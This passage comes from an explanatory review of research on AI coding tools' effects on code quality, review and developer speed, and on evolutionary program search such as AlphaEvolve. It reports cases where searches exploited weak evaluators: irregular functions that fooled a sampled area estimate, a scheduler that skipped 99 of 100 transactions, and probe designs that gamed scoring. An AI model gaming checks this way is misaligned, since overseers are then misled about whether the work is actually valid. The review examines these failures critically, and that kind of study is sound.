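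After adoption, static analysis warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%, relative to the comparison projects. Complexity here is the whole codebase's total on a score that rises with features such as nested branches. Both increases lasted through the six months after adoption that the researchers plotted. The gain in speed was temporary, with commits (saved sets of changes) 55% higher in the first month, 14.5% higher in the second, and no higher after that. Averaged over the whole period, commits rose by only 2.6%, which could easily be chance.

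Worse code may explain only part of the slowdown in these projects. He and colleagues fitted a second model that follows each project from month to month, and found that higher complexity and more warnings led to less new code later. But they estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think it likely that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it, though the instruction file usually stays in the project. Projects worked faster in months when developers were still editing that file.

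The second model also suggests that the 30.3% increase in warnings came mainly from adopters having more code. Once the model accounts for the size of the codebase, Cursor has no detectable effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher after this adjustment. That is the better measure of whether the code itself was different, and it is much smaller than the headline figure.

Half of the 806 projects had three contributors or fewer, and open-source volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like. A company with compulsory code review might have caught more of the problems or kept people using Cursor longer. The models behind Cursor have also improved a lot since early 2025.

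### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to agents that open pull requests themselves, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. They counted a project as an adopter from its first agent-written pull request, and included only projects with at least ten of these. They then separated 401 projects that showed no sign of other AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI-assisted editor.

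The table sets their results beside those for Cursor. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

| Change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI | Agents, earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

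Agents sped up projects that were new to AI, and the increase in output lasted through the six months of follow-up. Projects that already used an AI editor sped up only briefly, if at all, possibly because they had already made most of the easy gains. They were also larger and more popular, averaging about 8,100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) compared with 1,500 for the projects new to AI, and popular projects may take longer to review what an agent submits.

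Complexity rose in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues report that warnings did too, but in the group with earlier AI use, the 19.0% increase is compatible with no change. The evidence for that group is weaker in general because it comes from 117 adopters and only 73 comparison projects. Complexity in the adopters' projects was also already rising relative to the comparison projects two months before the first agent-written pull request. An agent can't have caused that earlier rise unless people were already using it without leaving a trace. Some of the 42.9% increase in complexity may therefore be due to the earlier AI tools, or to whatever made the team want an agent.

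### More code or worse code?

If a project's size and its number of warnings both double, there is more to fix, but the code is no worse per line. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) show how much a study's findings depend on whether it counts total problems or problems per line. They followed 74 Java projects that adopted agents and 77 that did not, for 13 months each. They counted flaws in how the parts of a program depend on each other, rather than flaws inside functions. One such flaw is a cycle, where package A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, so nobody can change one without considering the other two.

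The number of such flaws barely changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82) while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. That drop reflects the growth in code rather than an improvement in the architecture. The unchanged count is still mildly good news, because the results for Cursor had led Larsen and Moghaddam to expect an increase. But nearly all the flaws are cycles, so the total is weak evidence about the rarer types, and six months after adoption is a short time for the structure of a large program to decay. The code was also still growing faster than in the comparison projects when the study ended.

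Results also differed between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which projects in the study of autonomous agents had stored written instructions for AI tools with their code. Such a file might tell an agent to name its constants or to run the project's style checker before finishing. Among projects with no earlier AI use, complexity rose by 52.7% in those without such files and by 26.7% in those with at least one. Warnings rose by 24.1% without them and 14.0% with them. The projects with instructions still added more lines than the others, although their commits rose a little less.

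The evidence for this remedy is thin, though it looks easy to adopt. Both estimates of complexity are imprecise, and if they were independent, a gap this large would turn up by chance nearly one time in five. That figure is rough because the estimates share comparison projects. Teams that write instructions for agents may also review and test more carefully, and they may use better models. The researchers recorded which projects had instructions at the end of the study, so some teams may have written theirs months after adopting an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer the result as a hypothesis, which an experiment could settle fairly easily by giving agents the same tasks with and without the files.

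### What happens to the code after merging

Project totals can't show which problems an AI introduced. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined individual commits instead. They collected 302,600 commits that carried the signature of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. For each commit, they ran static analysis on the code before and after, and counted a new issue only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of the project.

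About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Nearly nine in ten were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or error handling that catches every error without reporting it. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. Age made little difference, with 21.3% of issues less than three months old surviving, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If projects cleaned up steadily, fewer of the older issues should have survived. It seems more likely that an issue is either removed soon or stays, although the older and newer commits came from different tools and projects.

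Some of the examples were ordinary bugs. In Intel's camera library librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the error lasted three weeks. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed a variable that did not exist, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In the archiving program ArchiveBox, someone repaired an overly broad error handler within hours. Liu and colleagues also count an issue as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so an issue that disappeared was not necessarily repaired.

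The commits made with AI tools fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The most common security warning was about file paths built from values that might not be safe, the same flaw as in the unpacking function from the first section. Such a warning marks a place where an attack might be possible, and many of these places may be harmless.

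The study has no human-written code for comparison, because Liu and colleagues did not trust any sample of commits to be free of AI. Developers left unused variables in their code long before 2021, so without that comparison the study can't show whether 22.7% is high.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compare agents with people. From about 110,000 pull requests opened in the summer of 2025, they sampled 1,560 merged commits for each of five agents and for humans, and followed the added lines for three weeks. Agents' lines were more likely to be changed or deleted. The differences were clearly not due to chance, but they were small. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups), the gap in survival was between 0.05 and 0.14. Rework is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because code changes when a project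 is young and busy as well as when the code is wrong, and most of the agents' pull requests went to projects with no stars.

### Merging as a sign of quality

A merged pull request has not necessarily been reviewed by a person. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within about 30 seconds of opening, which is too little time to review much code. Either the developer had already looked at the code in another window, or nobody had looked at it.

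Merge rates also depend on how each tool works. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2025, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests but only 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex lets the developer revise the work in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft at once and revises it in public. Without the drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%, so the first two figures do not support ranking Codex above Copilot on quality.

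*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 pull requests in which agents tried to tidy up existing Python code without changing what it does. Developers merged 322 of them, of which 129 introduced new code-quality warnings and 27 introduced new security warnings. Most of the quality warnings concerned conventions such as overlong lines, and many of the same pull requests removed older warnings. Perhaps more telling, only 14.9% of the commits measurably improved maintainability, the usual reason for tidying code.

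*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and found that about 16% introduced a new issue. Some of these issues were bugs, most often a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crashes the program when that line runs. The size of the agents' changes explained most of the large apparent differences between them. One Cursor pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Because the sample contains only merged fixes, it shows that reviewers let some problems through, but not how many they stopped. The link between merging and quality may be weak, but these data can't measure it.

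Secrets such as passwords and access keys are a clearer test of review, because a genuine one should never be in public code. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that human and automated review missed 81.1% of the genuine secrets in agents' pull requests. However, people working alongside the agents had introduced 67.6% of those secrets. The humans and their tools are therefore partly at fault, and banning agents would leave most of the problem in place.

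The same study found at least one security weakness in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests, whereas Liu and colleagues found that only 1.7% of commits introduced a security issue. Differences in what the studies counted as a security problem must account for most of this gap. Sakib and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and 82.3% of what it flagged concerned the integrity of outside components that the project relies on. Liu and colleagues ran a conventional analyser on the program's source code and left out configuration files. A percentage of "insecure" contributions means little unless the reader knows which detector the study used.

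### What repositories don't record

All these studies depend on visible traces of AI. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with some sign of agent use had no trace of it in their commits. Some of those teams may have set up an agent and never used it. Others turn off the agent's signature, and some use instruction files to tell the agent never to sign its work. A fifth of projects with instruction or settings files keep all of them out of the shared code.

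Hidden AI use in comparison projects mostly makes the estimated effects too small. If half of those projects secretly use AI, and it affects them in the same way, the estimate will be only about half of the true effect. Larsen and Moghaddam estimated hidden use among their comparison projects at 8.9%, which would hardly change the result. That figure was plausible for their period, but agents now draft more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests, so projects without AI are getting harder to find. In the Cursor study by He and colleagues, 382 of the 806 Cursor projects also showed signs of other AI tools. They describe their result as the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people already used, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI compared with none.

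Self-selection is harder to correct because the direction of the bias is unknown. Teams that disclose in a shared file that they use an agent may be enthusiasts who accept everything it writes, or careful engineers who write down rules for it. Matching projects by size and activity doesn't reveal which kind of team runs them.

Most of these studies also use static analysis as a proxy for harm. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 of their issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms. The analyser also misses mistakes that look like normal code, such as printing a password along with other settings. None of the studies counts crashes, break-ins or hours of lost work. The experiments on maintainability suggest that a 40% rise in complexity may do less harm than it seems to, at least when agents maintain the code.

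Some widely quoted figures come from companies that sell tools for measuring or reviewing code. GitClear reported that code was being rewritten sooner, and duplicated more, after Copilot appeared. As Robbes and colleagues point out, GitClear compared periods before and after Copilot's release without knowing which code involved AI. In the example with the warnings, this would mean attributing all 40 extra warnings to the tool because there is no second group to subtract. Studies with comparison groups give mixed results on duplication. The Cursor study and the study of autonomous agents found no clear rise, but in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' reanalysis of the projects with no earlier AI use, the share of duplicated lines rose by 14–15%, with or without instruction files. GitClear's figures may accurately describe the code of its customers and other projects, but they are weak evidence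 that AI caused the changes, and the company benefits if people worry about code quality.

### What developers say about AI tools

Surveys can cover private companies and unlabelled AI use, which repository studies miss. In these surveys, nearly all developers now use AI coding tools. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites a survey by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, in which 92.6% of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies used an AI coding tool at least once a month.

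In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers around the world, more respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). The most common complaint, from 66%, was that AI answers are almost right but not quite, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code takes more time. These responses are consistent with the experiments on correctness, in which some incorrect code passed the tests. But the survey dates from mid-2025, and the tools it covered are now several generations old.

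Survey answers about AI's effect on working time deserve more suspicion. METR tested such impressions in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2% to 40% longer, according to a participant's account on domenic.me. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

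The participants were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect on their working time, which can be measured directly. This may be partly because waiting for a model or correcting its output feels less like work than typing does. Robbes and colleagues note that the participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code.

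The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial with tools from late 2025. Developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR believes the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most would make it look less useful than it is.

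METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that time per task no longer measures how much work gets done, because many developers now run several agents at once on different tasks. A task might take three hours by the clock while its developer finishes two others. METR concluded that newer models do speed developers up but that this kind of trial can't reliably measure by how much, and it is changing the design. It also reports that some developers claim very large gains, which it treats with caution because of the earlier result.

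The trial measured speed, so it doesn't directly show that developers misjudge quality. But quality is harder to judge than speed, since a mistake may not surface for months. The overconfidence of AI users in the earlier security experiment also suggests that developers misjudge quality.

### Reports from maintainers

Maintainers have to check the AI-written work that other people submit. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. For years, curl paid outsiders who found security flaws. In a July 2025 blog post, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless text from AI tools. Only about 5% of all the reports identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a small team for between half an hour and three hours. The project stopped paying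 for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit worthless ones.

Yet AI also found real bugs in curl. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI-assisted analysis tools. Stenberg's team had merged about 50 fixes by the following month. Most fixed small bugs rather than security holes, but people had already tested and analysed the code for decades.

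One project's experience can't show how common valid or worthless AI-assisted reports are. It does suggest why maintainers disagree so much about AI, since they have to spend time checking bad reports that took their senders almost no effort. A polished, confident report used to be a sign that somebody had put in hours of work. The worthless reports to curl were often polished too, so the team had to check the code each time to tell whether a report was valid.

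## New constructions and algorithms found by automated program search

The maintainers of curl had to check by hand whether each AI-written report was correct. For some problems, a short program can do the checking, so a language model can make thousands of attempts without anyone reading them. Evolutionary coding agents, which work this way, have set records in mathematics and sped up software at Google, although it is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributed to these results.

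### How the search works

A common test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles can have different sizes but must not overlap, and the aim is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. One easy arrangement is a five-by-five grid of circles with a radius of 0.1, plus a 26th circle with a radius of about 0.041 in the gap between four neighbours. The radii then add up to about 2.541.

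To start a search, a person describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which might only draw that grid. The person also supplies an evaluator, which takes just a few lines for this problem:

```
for each pair of circles:
    reject if the distance between centres is less than the sum of the radii
for each circle:
    reject if any part of it lies outside the square
score = sum of the 26 radii
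```

The system keeps a pool of programs and their scores. In each round, it picks a few programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model. The model writes a changed version, which might start from a different layout or add a step that pushes overlapping circles apart. The system runs the new program, the evaluator scores the result, and the program joins the pool, where later rounds can build on it. Many systems also keep some lower-scoring programs that work differently, so that the pool doesn't fill up with near-copies of one idea.

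The model edits programs instead of moving the circles itself. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that this helps because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, so searching through programs tends to avoid the many messy arrangements where an ordinary search gets stuck. If the best arrangement has no short description, the model can write a program that searches for a good one. That program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One slow call to the model can then start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

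For 26 circles, the best known sum of radii before these systems was 2.634, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 in 2025, and an open system called ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 later that year. ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.00012 is too large to be explained by its evaluator's looser tolerance for rounding errors. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap between circles, while ShinkaEvolve's allows one ten-millionth. Enlarging all 26 circles to use up that allowance would add only about a millionth to the sum, though that could change the ranking of results that differ only in the sixth decimal place.

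The 26-circle problem is also becoming a poor test of new systems because good answers are now online. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that can search the web while it works on a problem. In one query, the system looked for a file with the coordinates of a packing that scores about 2.635977, so that the next program could use them directly.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its open versions

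Google DeepMind began this line of work in 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model and did not benefit from larger models. FunSearch still found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain high-dimensional grid with no three on a line.

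AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, and stronger models improve its results. It can test each program for hours on many machines, whereas FunSearch had to finish each test within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can therefore work on problems where each attempt takes a lot of computation to test, such as training part of an AI model.

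AlphaEvolve's code is not public, although Google Cloud now offers the system to customers. Several open systems copy its loop, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025), the last of which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The loop can be very simple. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls a model once per round and keeps only the current best program to build on. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings.

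### AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics and at Google

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's launch announcement for the system of the same name, describes tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the maximum number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous best. The proven upper limit is 868, so much better arrangements may exist. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, though a later section discusses whether that was new.

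AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own software and chip design. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it. It sped up one matrix multiplication routine in Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those two percentages imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips.

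Outsiders can't check these figures, and Google DeepMind benefits from impressive ones. But a year of use in data centres is a stricter test than a benchmark, since a scheduling rule that suited only past data would probably stop saving capacity as the jobs changed. The circuit also had to pass a check that it still computed the same results.

A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that a circuit design from AlphaEvolve was part of its next generation of AI chips. It also reported that Spanner, Google's database, now writes 20% less data for each request, and that new compiler strategies reduce the storage compiled software takes up by nearly 9%. A tool that corrects DNA sequencing errors now leads to 30% fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants, and the share of cases in which an AI model finds a workable way to run an electricity grid rose from 14% to more than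 88%. AlphaEvolve also improved lower bounds on several Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before it has to contain certain patterns.

Some customers also report gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year, which implies that those routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year. The announcement includes only the most significant successes, so it can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to help.

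*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports more mixed results with AlphaEvolve, which researchers used to redesign probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The new designs improved less on test data than their scores during the search had suggested, and the search sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator. The researchers found that AlphaEvolve can greatly improve a starting program, but that building a good evaluator takes a lot of work.

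### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures along with the successes. The system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The improvements ranged from substantial to tiny:

| Problem | Better is | Best before AlphaEvolve | With AlphaEvolve |
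|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |

A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6, since 1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, and so on. Its score is the square of its size divided by n, which is 16/6, or about 2.667, and lower scores are better. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166, for a score of 128²/6,166, or about 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this by itself. The researchers then gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known mathematical construction, and it used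 this code to reach 2.6390.

Even a hint that didn't include a method could make a large difference. In one problem, the goal was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set in a finite grid, which is a set of points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve initially found only sets much larger than the best known ones. When the researchers told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched that size. Researchers can't give this hint on a truly open problem, because they don't know what is achievable.

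Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. The team needed, on average, at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, instead describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right if setting up one problem is quick but learning what to ask for is slow. Georgiev and colleagues also say they got better with practice.

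The search repeatedly exploited evaluators that were not strict enough. On the first problem the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated the area under curves by sampling. The system always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function that made the estimate wrong, so it got an impossibly high score. The search can also exploit an evaluator that checks only selected points to see whether a function is positive, by finding one that is negative between them.

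Better evaluators can rule out these false passes. For the problem with the irregular functions, the researchers say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. For kissing numbers, rounding errors often leave tiny overlaps between balls. The researchers accepted an arrangement only if the total overlap was below roughly 10⁻²⁰, small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

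Some results also depended on how long the search ran. On the second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. The mathematicians Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 using a standard gradient-based optimisation method. After seeing this, the researchers ran AlphaEvolve for longer. This time it also used gradients, and it reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 steps. They expect more steps to improve the result further.

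For a few problems, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works at every size instead of the best object at one size. This produced slightly smaller Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite grids of three, four and five dimensions. In one three-dimensional case, Google's Deep Think model proved a formula for the size of the sets, and a third system translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard to translate, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that the four-dimensional construction matched a published one almost everywhere. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, although its language models could have seen it in training.

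Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had put in the time and effort to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### Zarankiewicz numbers for less than $30

Researchers outside Google have found new mathematical results with the open systems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenEvolve to a problem from 1951. In the version studied there, each cell of a grid holds a zero or a one, and the goal is to place as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. This maximum is called a Zarankiewicz number.

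The evaluator for this problem can be exact. A grid with 11 rows and 21 columns has 219,450 ways to choose three rows and three columns, and a computer can check them all quickly. OpenEvolve found a valid grid of this size with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that no such grid can have more, so 116 is the exact maximum. OpenEvolve also settled the maximum for 11×22 grids (121 ones) and 12×22 grids (132 ones). The search for each grid size cost less than $30.

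Bhan and colleagues also report new lower bounds for 41 other sizes. As far as the researchers know, nobody had published specific lower bounds for those sizes, so the new bounds had no earlier ones to beat. They also ran the search on seven sizes where the exact value was already known, and it reached that value for only four, so some of the 41 bounds are probably not the best possible.

The programs that produced the best grids were also less inventive than the term "algorithm discovery" suggests. Of the seven programs that reached an optimal grid, two did little more than print a grid stored in their own code. Three others started from a stored grid, removed some 1s at random and tried to add more back. Bhan and colleagues think this method could be useful for grids of other sizes. The grids from all seven programs are equally valid.

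### The scheduler that skipped 99 jobs

Computer systems research seems well suited to this kind of search, because speed and cost are easy to measure. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, compares three evolutionary systems on several such tasks. One task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The best program from a system called AdaEvolve scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

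It did this by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99. The evaluator checked that the schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that every transaction was included. The best program from OpenEvolve exploited the same gap less obviously, by dropping about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three test workloads. Only the third system, EvoX, scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last when the systems were compared by their best of 40 runs.

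Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of this trick. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and a 44% chance in ten. Running more searches and keeping the best result therefore raises the chance that the winner is a false pass. The trick was easy to notice here because the score was so implausible. If the program had skipped only five transactions, the result might have looked like a modest, believable improvement.

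### How much the evolution adds

None of these results shows that the evolutionary part of the search is necessary. A simpler system could ask a model for many programs and keep the best one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares this approach with the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it.

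Two simple methods were tested. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, shows the model three randomly chosen ones that ran successfully, and asks for another 20. It repeats this for ten generations before starting again. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. Each had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

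| Problem | Better is | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
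| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results aren't evidence that the simpler methods are better. But if ShinkaEvolve had a large advantage, it should have shown up.

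The kissing number problem is the main exception to the idea that the choice of search method matters little. None of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve's lower bound of 593, so cheap sampling can't reproduce all of AlphaEvolve's results. This doesn't show that evolutionary search made the difference, because AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge built into its setup.

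For the uncertainty inequality, changing the problem's setup helped more than changing the search method. The inequality concerns how far from zero a function and its Fourier transform can still take negative values. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, built their functions from the same four terms, taken from an earlier mathematical paper, and all reached 0.3521, improving the previous record of 0.3523 by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the terms to reduce rounding problems and allowed eight of them. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement of 0.0039, about 20 times as large. A person had to change the setup because it was part of the evaluator, which the search systems could not modify.

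The prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles includes the best known result and suggests particular optimisation methods. The system reached its record sum in all three runs with this prompt, and in one run out of three with a plain description of the problem. The same hints made both simple methods perform slightly worse, so a comparison between systems can depend on whose prompt the researchers use.

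Results also depend on luck, which varies from run to run. When Oved and colleagues ran EvoX 40 times on the 26 circles, the average result was 2.614 and the best was 2.636. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last of the three systems if each had one run, and first if each had 40. Papers in this field often report a single run, and rankings based on single runs could easily be wrong.

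Older methods can also compete. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues expressed circle packing as equations and inequalities and gave them to general-purpose optimisation software. For 32 circles in a square, this produced a sum of radii of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. The approach also matched almost all the other best known packings of this kind. Two of the researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the programs, but anyone can check the packings. The paper also mentions a project in which OpenEvolve's search ended with a program that calls an existing optimisation routine. In such cases, the language model's main contribution may be choosing a standard tool that fits the problem.

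### Tuning constants

A final score can't show whether a search found a new idea or just better settings for an old one. To tell these apart, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded every step of 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The resulting dataset, EvoTrace, covers four evolutionary systems, five language models, six mathematical tasks and ten from programming contests.

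In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted from the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. Some of this could be sensible backtracking after a failed edit, and some lines are so common that almost any program contains them. But the share of copied lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that a growing part of the systems' effort goes into repeating earlier work.

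The most common type of edit changed the constants in a program, such as the number of rounds it runs or the size of its steps. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it faster or added an outside library were more likely to raise the score. Library edits seemed to help most, but there were only 104 of them, and the language model that sorted the edits was unreliable at recognising them.

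Pelleriti and colleagues then measured how much of a run's success tuning could explain. They took a program from the middle of a run and kept its structure fixed. They tuned only its constants, typically six of them, with a standard method that uses the results so far to choose what to try next. It had just 24 tries. The tuning gap is the difference between the two best scores:

tuning gap = best score of the whole evolutionary run − best score from tuning one program

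Suppose the program from the middle of a run packs circles whose radii sum to 2.60, the full run ends at 2.63, and tuning raises the middle program to 2.62. Tuning then achieves two-thirds of the later improvement, leaving a tuning gap of 0.01. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning did at least as well as the remaining rounds of evolution.

In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the run's final program scored no better than an earlier program from the same run after tuning. In one run on a geometry problem, the final score was 0.521, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. So on these problems, the later rounds mostly achieved what tuning could have done with much less computation.

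This is little evidence about the earlier rounds, since the tuned programs already contained whatever structure the search had found by then. Tuning might have done much worse on the starting programs. Fifteen programs from short runs are also a small sample, and AlphaEvolve's records came from longer searches with more expert help. Reporting the tuning gap alongside a new record would take little extra work and would show whether the same pattern holds there.

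Pelleriti and colleagues also tried to repeat 36 breakthroughs by giving a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score and were almost never the same program. The researchers see this as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible, which seems generous for problems where the competition is over small margins. With the 26 circles, for example, even the simple grid gets 96% of the record.

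### Does it matter how the search found the result?

For mathematical constructions, a better bound is a real result however someone reached it. An arrangement of 593 balls proves that 593 is possible, and would do so even if it had come from tuning, luck or a conventional optimiser. The evaluator checks everything the claim requires, so the result stands even though most of the search was wasteful.

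The reply supports the result, which can be valuable even if a simpler method would have found it too. But a new record doesn't show that evolution works better than sampling or that the language model had an original idea, two claims people often attach to such results. Gideoni and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaEvolve, whose launch presented a search method and a list of discoveries together.

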